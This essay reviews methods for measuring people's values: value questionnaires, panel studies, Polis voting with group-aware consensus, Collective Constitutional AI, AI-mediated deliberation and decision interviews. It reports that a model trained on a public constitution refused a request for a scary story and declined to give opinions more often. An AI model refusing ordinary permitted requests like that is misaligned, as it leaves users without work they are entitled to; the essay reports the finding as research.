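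Schwartz's portraits overlap less with political statements than the Moral Foundations Questionnaire does, but some overlap remains. One of the universalism portraits describes a man who "believes everyone should have equal opportunities in life". To measure the political value of equality, Schwartz and colleagues asked people whether society should do whatever is necessary to ensure that "everyone has equal opportunities to succeed". Anyone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other, and the correlation between universalism and equality (0.34) is among the highest in the study. One of the security portraits in the European Social Survey is also arguably political, since it describes someone who wants a strong state that can defend its citizens.

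The strongest correlation in the 15-country study, 0.45, is between tradition and traditional morality. Both definitions refer to religion and established custom. Some of the connection must be real, since people who respect custom in their own lives have an obvious reason to want society to protect it. But researchers can't tell from the figure how much of it comes from asking a similar question twice. They could find out by recalculating the correlation without the portraits that resemble the political questions.

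Overlap in wording is a less likely explanation for the link between security and free enterprise, because no portrait mentions markets. It also can't explain why the link was positive in the West and negative in Poland, Slovakia and Ukraine, since similar wording should push the correlation in the same direction everywhere. These correlations are weak, but they are better evidence than the high ones are that something other than politics lies behind political opinions.

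### Do values come before politics?

Even a questionnaire whose value items don't overlap with political statements might measure the effects of politics. *Suggestions for the ESS core module from Shalom Schwartz* (Schwartz, 2023) describes values as motivations that "guide, justify or explain" attitudes and actions. A value has to come before an opinion it guides, but people can also find a value to justify an opinion they already hold.

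To see whether values or politics come first, researchers interview the same people several times. They check whether someone's values at one interview predict a later change in their politics, and vice versa. These studies have reached opposite conclusions.

*Party Identification and Core Political Values* (Goren, 2005) used a national panel of Americans interviewed in 1992, 1994 and 1996. Their party identification was more stable than their support for equal opportunity, limited government, traditional family values or moral tolerance. Party identification also shaped all of these values over time except traditional family values, and none of them shaped party identification. On this evidence, many Americans who say they believe in limited government believe in it partly because they are Republicans.

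Evans and Neundorf (2018), in *Core Political Values and the Long-Term Shaping of Partisanship*, found the reverse in England. They followed 7,582 people between 1991 and 2007 and classified them as leftist, centrist or rightist by their answers to six statements, such as "Private enterprise is the best way to solve Britain's economic problems". Values were about twice as stable as partisanship. Rightists became more likely to support the Conservatives at the next interview (coefficient 0.80), but the effect of supporting the Conservatives on becoming a rightist was indistinguishable from zero (−0.06). The pattern held for younger and older people, for richer and poorer, and across levels of education.

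The difference between the countries may be real. Evans and Neundorf point out that earlier research also found that party loyalty influenced policy preferences more in the United States than in Britain. Their own results also depend on the political situation. Leftist values had three times as much effect on later support for Labour between 1991 and 1995, when the main parties were far apart, as between 1997 and 2007, when the parties had converged. Party loyalty did not shape values in either period. More recent American data again suggest that politics influences values. Between 2016 and 2020, hostility to the other party predicted how extreme people's political values later became better than extreme values predicted later hostility.

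Both studies measured core political values, so neither shows whether politics affects answers to Schwartz's portraits. *Voting and Values* (Vecchione, Caprara and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to testing this, because it measured both basic values and core political values in the same Italians before and after the 2006 election. People's votes changed their core political values but not their basic values. The change was larger among those who had been undecided before the election, possibly because they learned what they believed by choosing a party.

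This is good evidence that wording matters, since the same event affected answers to the political questions but not to the portraits. However, the evidence comes from one election in one country, and a single vote is a weak influence compared with thirty years of belonging to a party, which might still slowly change basic values.

The evidence leans towards politics shaping moral foundations more than the reverse. In *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) analysed three panels from two countries. They found that political attitudes were stable over time, and some evidence that these attitudes predict moral foundations better than moral foundations predict them. Two of them had earlier found that moral foundations were less stable than political attitudes and showed little sign of genetic influence. Both findings fit poorly with a theory that treats the foundations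 as lasting products of evolution. "We tailor what we find acceptable to our politics," Hatemi said in Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*.

Hatemi and colleagues limit their conclusion to moral evaluations "as measured by" the questionnaire. This limit is important because their result may mean either that morality follows politics or that the questionnaire measures morality poorly, since statements about the roles of men and women pick up political attitudes directly. They found no sign that problems with the questionnaire explained their earlier results, but a panel study can't rule out a deeper moral sense that the questions don't measure.

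Newer work supports the view that values influence policy opinions. In *The Impact of Values on Issue Stances*, Vishwanath (2025) compared voters' answers with their own earlier answers in six American panels from 1992 to 2020. This removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as where they grew up. When voters' traditionalist or egalitarian values changed, their opinions on policies changed too. These are again core political values, so the finding is about how political values affect policy opinions. It is compatible with Goren's finding, since a party could shape a voter's belief in equality, which could then shape her opinion on health insurance.

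People's politics can affect their answers even when the questions don't mention politics. *Reconsidering the link between self-reported personality traits and political preferences* reports five studies, including panels from three countries and two survey experiments. People's politics had a small effect on how they described their own personalities, about as large as the effect of personality on politics. A conservative who thinks of conservatives as orderly, for example, may call himself orderly for that reason. The same could happen with Schwartz's portraits, which seem closer to politics than personality questions do. He could say he resembles a person who respects tradition because he thinks conservatives respect tradition.

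Overall, the evidence supports measuring basic values with portraits more than it supports treating core political values or moral foundations as causes of political views. But the case for portraits is weaker than it looks, because most of the panel studies used political questions and researchers have tested portraits less.

### What a score can't record

Researchers can compare far more people with portraits than with open interviews. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a newer version on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. It divides the circle into 19 values and measured 15 of them reliably in the vast majority of groups. No interviewer interprets the answers or decides what to ask next, so none can steer a respondent towards a more acceptable value. In the 15-country study, people in 11 countries filled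 in the form on paper.

The scores are less precise for a single person than for a group. Tradition had the lowest reliability of the ten values in that study (0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect), partly because its few portraits cover both humility and religious faith. A devout man who likes to boast and a modest atheist would both get middling scores.

The form also gives no context. A nurse may follow every rule at work and ignore her family's customs at home, but she has to rate how much she is like the person in each portrait in general. She has to average over situations in which she acts differently, and the researcher never learns which ones she was thinking of.

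Words can also mean different things to people with different politics. One of the self-direction portraits describes a person who likes to be free. A libertarian might think of freedom from taxes and permits, while a socialist might think of a worker who can leave a bad job without losing her health insurance. Both could answer "very much like me". The Moral Foundations Questionnaire had the same problem with "fairness", which can mean equal shares or shares in proportion to effort. A revised version, published in 2023, measures equality and proportionality separately. That solves the problem for one word, but only because researchers already knew how people disagreed about it.

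Most importantly, a rating doesn't include the respondent's reasons. Suppose a woman says "Abortion is murder" mainly because she wants to protect those who can't protect themselves. She might identify with the universalism portraits, which describe concern for the welfare of all people. But in the 12 non-communist countries, people who scored high on universalism tended to support traditional morality less. Her answers would look like an exception, and the form has no space for her to explain that she counts the unborn among "all people".

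## Open statements, and what is done with the divisive ones

Polis is an open-source website where participants write statements and vote on each other's. The woman who counts the unborn among "all people" could say so directly there, in at most 140 characters, and others could respond only by voting. Polis doesn't separate personal values from political statements before the vote, so organisers can only try to separate them afterwards, mainly by looking at who agreed with what.

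### From a statement to a map of opinion

In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the platform they built and follow one consultation on it, about how Taiwan should treat Uber. Organisers begin with a question, preferably a broad one, since a leading question such as "Should we ban all guns?" doesn't suit the method. They can add a few statements of their own, called seeds, so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Anyone who thinks a view is missing can write a new statement, which the software sends to other participants.

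Moderators remove some statements. In the Uber consultation, about 100 people wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators kept 98 and rejected those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Small and colleagues admit that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators".

The software records each vote as 1, −1 or 0 and replaces missing votes with the average vote on that statement. It drops people who voted fewer than seven times. Then it finds the two directions in which people's votes vary most (a method called principal components analysis) and uses them to draw a map that places people who vote alike close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five opinion groups. In Taiwan there were two, one in favour of Uber and one against.

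The software never analyzes the text of the statements. Small and colleagues say the same algorithms would work on pictures or sound recordings. Polis would not distinguish "Abortion is murder" from a careful description of what someone tries to protect in her own life if the same people voted the same way on both.

Polis also needs divisive statements, because it can only form groups where people vote differently. When choosing the next statement to show, the current version favours those that help place people on the map, along with new and popular ones. For each group, it lists the statements that members were much more likely to support than everyone else was, so the divisive statements stay visible as a description of each side. Organisers who want common ground sort the same statements by a different score.

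### Group-aware consensus

That score is group-aware consensus (GAC). If *A*<sub>g</sub> people in group *g* agreed with a statement and *N*<sub>g</sub> people in the group voted on it, passes included, then

GAC = ∏<sub>g</sub> (*A*<sub>g</sub> + 1) / (*N*<sub>g</sub> + 2)

where ∏ means that the fractions for all the groups are multiplied together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the documentation page for the score under a slightly different name, explains that each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 put that estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and they soften the effect of the first few votes.

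Suppose 200 people, in groups of 150 and 50, all vote on two statements:

| | Agree in group of 150 | Agree in group of 50 | Total | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 140 | 5 | 145 | 141/152 × 6/52 ≈ 0.11 |
| Statement Y | 98 | 32 | 130 | 99/152 × 33/52 ≈ 0.41 |

X has more votes, but Y scores almost four times as high because most people in both groups accept it, which is what the score is meant to reward. According to the documentation, even one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring high.

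The result depends heavily on how people are grouped, as the Computational Democracy Project warns. If an organiser treated all 200 people as one group, X would win by 0.72 to 0.65. Extra groups also lower every score. A statement that 80 percent of each group accepts gets about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so a cut-off that suits one consultation may be far too strict for another.

A statement can also score badly without being divisive, since a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. If someone describes an unusual personal value, most readers may pass because they have never thought about it. Her statement then ranks below a bland one, even though nobody objects to hers.

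In the Uber consultation, whether a statement was divisive often depended on its wording. Uber's opponents tended to disagree that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they didn't dispute that the taxi service could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer, but both wanted safety to come first. This is some evidence that people on opposite sides of a policy can share an underlying concern, and that they sometimes find it by rewording their statements. But "safety" is about as vague as "freedom". The groups also agreed that drivers should have liability insurance, which is specific enough to put into law but is a policy rather than a value.

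### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-known use of Polis to guide an AI system is Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write a constitution with the public.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. They accepted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because pilots without this condition had produced poor data. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

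Moderators kept 275 of those statements, about a quarter. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive statements, irrelevant ones, and any too badly phrased to understand. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a list of principles couldn't give the model the means to report anything. These criteria don't exclude political statements, so an inoffensive political slogan about AI could stay.

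Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers kept the statements with the highest group-aware consensus. They had counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so they went down the public's list until they had 95 there too. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which therefore didn't reflect any view about how much agreement is enough. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85 percent of each group agrees, or if one group is unanimous and about 72 percent of the other agrees.

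*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly right, because a majority of all voters was not enough if one of the groups objected. But the score does not protect people who are in the minority within their own group, so a principle could be adopted even if fifteen percent of each group rejected it.

Two statements that failed for lack of agreement between the groups contradict each other. One said that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and the other that it should "prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". Other statements had too little support overall, including one against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, and one that AI should be an ordained minister.

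The researchers had written the two contradictory statements themselves, as seeds. They wrote 21 seeds in all and marked eight as potentially controversial, including statements about free speech, marginalized communities and support for democracy. Of those eight, only the one against conspiracy theories has a close counterpart among the constitution's 75 principles. At least nine of the other 13 were included, some of them merged with similar statements from participants. So the score removed most of the controversial seeds, as intended. But the number of seeds that survived casts some doubt on the researchers' view that the seeds probably made no material difference to the result.

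It is less clear that the score removed only ideology. A person can uphold responsibility in her own choices without caring about any party, and might well have voted for the statement about liberty for that reason. Somebody else might have voted for it because it sounded like their side. Both kinds of support were lost when the statement failed.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution, which left out the divisive statements, and a second on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. But its answers to opinion survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality.

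### Vague principles and political ones

Klingefjord and colleagues object that people in such a process agree on "arbitrary comments". But of the six examples they list, "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice" are not in the published constitution. Huang and colleagues cite the statement about advice as an example of one that failed because too few people agreed with it. A third, about rectifying historical injustices, was one of the controversial seeds and also failed. Only one of the six, that the AI should be unbiased and state only proven facts, is clearly in the constitution, and the researchers had first merged it with similar statements.

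The objection is still a good one, because the constitution contains statements that support it better than the critics' examples do. Under these statements, the model should pick the response that "has the most good qualities" or is "more convenient", "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". It's hard to imagine anyone voting against them, or using them to decide how to answer a girl who is considering an abortion.

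Other principles are quite specific. One is to show flexibility towards people with disabilities, and another is to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one and the public's model refused. So even a short principle seems to have affected behaviour, though the people who voted for it may not have wanted the model to refuse to write scary stories.

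Group-aware consensus may not have made the principles vague. Dong and colleagues found no stable link between vagueness and support from both sides, though none of their data came from this project. The task may have contributed more, because participants had to think of general rules for a chatbot without seeing examples of its behaviour. Huang and colleagues suggest showing such examples next time.

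Political statements also went into the constitution if hardly anyone disagreed with them. Its principles include respecting "universal equality" and other human rights, and choosing the response that least endorses slavery.

Some principles are both political and vague, such as choosing the response that "least promotes extreme beliefs" or opposing "harmful ideologies". A conservative and a liberal could both support these principles, each with the other's opinions in mind. Their votes would count as agreement between groups, and the model would be left to decide which beliefs are extreme.

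### Whether text can show the value behind it

Edelman and colleagues make a more general criticism of what they call "values-as-text", which is any approach that records values as strings of words without taking a position on what a value is or how it relates to other values. Polis statements, corporate mission statements and AI constitutions all belong in this category.

Part of their argument is that a constitution's wording can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose a constitution requires a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts does some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which kind of help matters, so the model has to rely on patterns from its training. A longer text may not solve this if it leaves out how helpfulness relates to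 learning or honesty.

If a procedure has no rule about what counts as a value, then a slogan, a lobbyist's phrase or a chatbot's suggestion that a user merely accepted is as valid an entry as any other. Readers can't tell from the text alone where an entry came from.

This is clearly true of Polis, whose software doesn't read the statements. Voting partly guards against slogans, since one that only one side likes will score low. But when a slogan such as "Abolish the Police" scores low, the concern behind it is lost too, unless somebody thinks to express that concern in a separate statement, as happened with the complaint about taxi drivers' manners.

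Defenders of open statements can reply that participants keep their own words and that anyone can inspect the filter. In a chatbot interview, by contrast, a model usually writes the final description of what the person values. Huang and colleagues published their seeds, the statements they merged, the votes, and the code that produced the constitution. Readers can use these to find faults and to check other people's criticisms. Without them, nobody could have noticed that the statement about advice had failed.

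The claim that the constitution is in people's own words is weaker, because the researchers edited the statements. They expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about AI and users. After selecting statements by their votes, they combined similar ones, so one principle now joins the common good, peaceful dialogue and flourishing communities, which participants had voted on only as three separate statements. Finally, they turned everything into instructions, most of which begin "Choose the response that". These changes are mostly minor, and it helps that the researchers published many of them.

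The values-as-text argument also doesn't show that text must be abandoned. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from their criticism because legal texts come with precedents and procedures for interpreting them. A public constitution could have something similar if participants judged particular cases as well as voting on principles, as Huang and colleagues propose. Judging cases would soon show whether two people who agree that an AI should avoid "extreme beliefs" mean the same thing by it.

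### Procedures that leave the dispute in

Some projects ask people directly about political questions and try to work with their disagreements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system of language models that writes joint statements for small groups. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

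The participants, all UK residents, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. In groups of about five, each person privately wrote an opinion, which averaged 65 words and usually included reasons. One model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members ranked the most promising drafts, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then ranked revised versions.

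In 75 groups, a randomly chosen participant acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over mediators who had some training and the promise of a bonus but weren't professionals. The criticisms also mattered, since members chose the revised statement over the original about two times in three. To rule out that people simply liked whatever came later, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions came from a machine that had not seen the criticisms, and groups ranked those revisions lower.

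Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements followed the majority but included dissenters' objections. A group split over the voting age would therefore get a paragraph that takes the majority's position and mentions the minority's objections. A filter such as the one in Collective Constitutional AI would probably have dropped the question. Outside raters thought the machine-written statements captured the majority's view better than the human-written ones did, but saw no significant difference in whether they included the minority's view.

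Members' opinions also moved closer together during the process, and support for the majority's position grew. That didn't happen when people only exchanged their opinions directly. This shift is useful in a procedure meant to produce agreement, but it is a problem for measuring what people valued beforehand. The procedure also produces a shared policy position, which draws on participants' reasons without identifying which of them are personal values.

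For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers instead of writing statements. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right response is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

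Ranking answers makes it harder to respond with a slogan, because the participant has to compare four actual replies to a question. But a ranking can't show whether someone put an answer first because it was kind or because it favoured their side. Participants' written explanations help show the reason. OpenAI used these explanations to check whether participants supported the intention behind a proposed change, although it didn't go back and ask them about the final proposals.

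Where participants as a whole disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI staff turned the difference into proposals. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some and rejected or postponed others. In that review, OpenAI also considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political persuasion. It left disagreements among participants to future research. Because the project focused on preferences that participants shared, it resembles Collective Constitutional AI more than its political prompts suggest. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment as a kind of public feedback the company is investing in.

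Newer work relies more on language models. The MIT thesis *Beyond majority common ground in human and AI decision systems* uses models with profiles based on survey data to predict how different groups would respond to a policy, so that researchers can screen proposals before putting them to people. The developers of Polis have experimented with using Anthropic's Claude to identify consensus with less human labour.

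Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that models designed to find agreement tend to write generic statements that nearly everyone can accept, and that these create "illusions of consensus". Her evidence comes mainly from developers' public statements, and she doesn't measure how generic the models' statements are. Raters in the British experiments judged the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', which counts against her claim, at least for that system. The people behind Polis take the risk seriously, and the Computational Democracy Project's guide discusses "the danger of engineering false consensus".

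Connor's most telling example, which involves no language model, comes from Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam. He tried Polis once. The software reported consensus, but his association couldn't see any connection between the statements people had agreed on or tell what the group was supposed to have concluded. He told Connor that real consensus requires people to discuss things in person. The association gave up Polis and began to build its own alternative.

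## Asking about past choices, and how accurate the answers are

Ratings and votes show which values and statements people accept, but not whether any of them has ever guided a decision. To find out, researchers usually ask people to describe something they did. Psychologists and market researchers developed the main methods decades ago to study pilots, fire commanders and shoppers, and MGE's interview applies the same idea to values. These methods assume that people can accurately say what guided them, which psychologists have long debated.

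### Critical incidents

In *The critical incident technique*, Flanagan (1954) set out a method that grew from his work with American airmen in the Second World War. Researchers collect reports of particular events in which someone's behaviour clearly helped or harmed the result. In one wartime study, researchers asked pilots back from combat to recall a time when they had felt badly disoriented in the air and to describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on.

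In Flanagan's example from industry, the interviewer asks a foreman to think of the last time he saw a subordinate do something that helped the group meet its production schedule. The interviewer then asks what led up to it, what exactly the person did, and why it helped. Asking about the most recent incident makes it harder for the foreman to pick a favourite story. The question about why it helped comes last so that he describes what happened before he starts to judge it.

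The foreman is reporting what he saw someone else do. A values researcher needs people to report on themselves, including thoughts nobody else could observe, so the answers depend even more on memory and honesty. According to the management website Changing Minds, the technique's key limitation is that it depends on the interviewee's memory and cooperation.

### What a fire commander noticed

The critical decision method, loosely based on Flanagan's technique, is a longer interview about a single incident. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) describe how they used it to study experienced fire commanders. A 1989 article by Klein, Roberta Calderwood and MacGregor presented it to a wider audience.

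The officer picks a recent fire that was hard to command and tells the whole story, while the interviewer interrupts as little as possible. Together they put the events on a timeline and mark the decision points, which are moments when someone could have chosen differently. At each one, the interviewer has a list of questions to draw on, including:

- "What was the decision/command objective?"
- "What information relevant to the decision was available and how was it obtained?"
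- "What other options were considered?"
- "How might a less experienced officer have behaved differently?"

Each interview takes about two hours. In one interview, a chief described a tanker truck full of jet fuel that had overturned and caught fire on a motorway ramp, with another tanker about fifty feet behind it. When he arrived, he saw the burning tank had split lengthwise. He was relieved, because an explosion was less likely than if it had broken in half. He called for foam and would not let his firefighters advance until they had streams of water to protect them.

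The incident shows what the chief was prepared to do to protect his crew while a tanker was burning. A questionnaire item on whether he valued their safety would not have shown this, because he would surely have said yes, like every other fire chief.

Still, Klein and MacGregor wanted to record skill rather than values. Their questions cover what the officer was trying to achieve and what he noticed, but not whether he thought the goal was worth upholding for its own sake. An interviewer studying values also has to ask that.

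They also found it "particularly difficult" to learn which cues officers had used when recognising a situation at once. Officers could name cues more easily when they had time to deliberate. The same problem probably affects values. A nurse who has spent thirty years noticing when patients are frightened may find it harder to say what she looks for than a student who learned it last month.

### Laddering

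*Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes a method that market researchers use to connect a product with a buyer's values. The interviewer starts from a feature the buyer prefers and keeps asking "Why is that important to you?" The answers usually move from attributes of the product to consequences for the buyer, and then to a value.

One of their examples concerns a shopper who always bought wine coolers (a mild drink sold in bottles) in the 12-ounce size. When the interviewer asked what the benefit was, the shopper said it was just habit. The interviewer then asked why the shopper wouldn't buy a 16-ounce bottle. The rest of the interview produced this ladder:

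| Level | Answer |
|---|---|
| Attribute | A 16-ounce bottle is larger |
| Consequence | It holds too much, and the drink gets warm |
| Consequence | The shopper has to throw some away, which wastes money |
| Value | The shopper runs the family budget and is responsible for spending it properly |

Responsibility to one's family is a personal value in the sense used here, since people uphold it for its own sake. Only a few questions led from the size of a bottle to this value.

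But the shopper's first answer was habit, and that may have been the true reason. The ladder shows that the shopper could connect the bottle with the family budget when pressed, but not that the shopper thought about the budget in the shop. Reynolds and Gutman don't see this as a problem, because they think people often have reasons they have never put into words, and that a good interviewer helps people discover them.

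Some of their techniques make it hard to tell whether respondents already held a value or came up with it during the interview. One respondent said that the carbonation in a wine cooler had no benefit and that he had "no particular reason" for liking it. The interviewer stayed silent until the respondent thought of something. By the end, carbonation had become a reward for mowing the lawn, and the researchers recorded "accomplishment" as the value. Another respondent couldn't explain why she drank coolers at friends' parties, so the interviewer asked why her friends served them. She guessed that they wanted to impress people, perhaps out of self-esteem. The ladder ends with "self-esteem", although she had attributed it to her friends, not herself.

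Laddering also depends on each answer being more personal than the last, which may not happen with political statements. If someone says "Abortion is murder" and the interviewer asks why that is important, the respondent may reply that the state has a duty to protect life. The respondent can go on defending the position for as long as the interviewer keeps asking.

Reynolds and Gutman found that asking about a specific occasion can help when an interviewee can't explain a preference. One man preferred wine coolers at parties but didn't know why their lower alcohol content mattered to him there. The interviewer asked when he had last drunk one at a party. It had been the previous weekend, and he remembered expecting a long evening and not wanting to get drunk. He was afraid of making a fool of himself and not being invited back, and he wanted to be part of the group.

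An interview usually takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three quarters of respondents produce two or three ladders, and the rest cannot get beyond one. Researchers know less about whether the ladders are correct. Two decades after the method became popular, *A hard look at hard laddering* (Phillips and Reynolds, 2009) still called for more work to validate both the interviews and the written version, in which people fill in their own ladders.

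### Why ask about a particular event

Most people have a general view of what they are like, and a question about a past choice makes them compare it with what they did. A father who considers himself patient will say so on a questionnaire, and he may be right. If an interviewer asks about the last time his son refused to do his homework, he might remember shouting, noticing that the boy was close to tears, and sitting down beside him. He might not have mentioned this in a general description of himself, but it shows more about what he cares about than the word "patient" does.

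The website Global Cognition makes a similar point about the critical decision method, in which participants don't have to rate their opinions or assess their own personality. Answering Schwartz's portraits is closer to self-assessment.

Asking about a particular event also connects a claim about values to something the person did. Under Taylor's definition, as Klingefjord and colleagues use it, a value must be used in making choices. Saying "I believe in honesty" doesn't show that on its own, but an account of telling a buyer about a car's faulty brakes might. There may also be witnesses to the event or a record of it. Klein and MacGregor point out in their interview guide that interviewers may be able to check some details of an officer's story against the incident report.

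Despite these advantages, a single event may be untypical. The father may have sat down beside his son once in three years. People also like to tell stories that show them at their best. Klein and MacGregor list it as a strength of their method that experts can talk about the incidents they are "most proud of". That does little harm in a study of expertise, where the best performances are the most instructive. In a study of values, it could make everyone look kinder and braver than they usually are.

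Records and witnesses can confirm what someone did, but not what guided the choice. Psychologists have tested experimentally whether people themselves know what guided them at the time.

### Stockings and bystanders

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They said that people explain a choice using their ideas about what would plausibly lead to such a choice. The explanation can still be right, but only because a plausible cause happened to be the real one.

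In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position. When asked directly whether it could have influenced them, almost everyone said no.

In another, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

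Nisbett and Wilson review research on bystanders, which is closer to the choices that matter in a values survey. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley showed in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. They asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no. In a values interview, one of these bystanders might sincerely explain that she stayed in her seat out of respect for a sick man's privacy.

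Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but say the attempt mostly failed because their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that they rigged the studies. But experiments on trivial influences, such as the position of a pair of stockings, can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons for changing jobs. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate when an influence was noticeable and plausible, as the pay in a new job would be.

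The shoppers may also have been partly right. Someone who said she chose the right-hand pair for its quality may have been comparing quality. She was wrong to think that quality determined her choice, since the pairs didn't differ. Her answer is still useful to a values survey because it may show what she was looking for, but it isn't evidence that quality guided her choice.

### When to trust what people say

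K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to this kind of scepticism in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that what people say about their thinking is reliable under certain conditions:

- They paid attention to the information at the time, so that it entered short-term memory.
- They report it while doing the task, or immediately afterwards.
- The question asks what went through their minds, not for an explanation or a general rule.

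A person who thinks aloud while multiplying two numbers meets all three conditions. The stocking shoppers met only the condition of answering straight away. They had probably never thought about the position of the stockings, and they had to say what had caused their choice.

An interview about a decision made last year meets the second condition poorly, because the respondent has to retrieve the experience from long-term memory, and Ericsson and Simon warned that people may fill gaps there with inference. The methods differ on the third condition. The critical decision method includes questions about what the officer saw and considered, which come close to what Ericsson and Simon recommend. "Why is that important to you?" calls for an explanation, which is the kind of answer they distrusted.

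### Choosing homes and films

The strongest evidence that people know what guided their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In the first three, participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two real films. Every option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. To keep participants from clicking through, the researchers made them wait seven seconds before each choice.

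Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers also estimated this from each person's 100 choices and compared the estimates with the ratings. If someone said that size mattered most and traffic hardly at all, her choices should show the same pattern.

The correlation between reported and estimated weights (1 would be perfect agreement) averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were only slightly lower, at 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were also fairly accurate about the weights of the attributes that mattered most to them, so their success didn't come only from knowing what they had ignored.

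The researchers also tested Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain their own choices much as an outsider would. They showed new participants all the choices that one person had made and paid them for guessing that person's weights correctly. These observers did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so people seem to know something about their own choices that an observer can't work out. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably comes from introspection, but they don't rule out memories of earlier choices or private theories that participants held about themselves.

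The result surprised specialists. The researchers described the task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure. Senior faculty made the least accurate predictions.

Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had relied on one or weighed several. Between 35 and 47 percent described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance. These errors matter less for a values survey, which is mainly meant to find out what people considered.

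Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Scores on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight did not predict accuracy, and neither did experience with that kind of choice or scores on a reasoning test. An interviewer therefore can't assume that respondents who seem thoughtful about themselves give more accurate answers.

Accurate reporting was much easier in these studies than it is in a values interview. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Participants saw the attributes in a table, made the same kind of choice 100 times, and reported on it a few minutes later. Someone describing a hard conversation with her sister has no table and has to decide for herself what the attributes were. Morris and colleagues also asked participants to describe their choices in their own words before showing them the list,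 but they did not analyse those descriptions, which are the kind of answer a values interview depends on.

Self-image mattered little either, since few people are ashamed of wanting a big kitchen. Morris and colleagues warn that in social choices people may not want to know about their biases, or may know and not want to say. Many of the choices interviewers ask about to learn someone's values are of this kind.

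### What people say they ignored

Economists run similar experiments to learn what people would pay for, say, a shorter commute. They often ask participants afterwards which attributes they ignored, because an ignored attribute can distort the estimates. They can then check whether the participants' choices match their answers.

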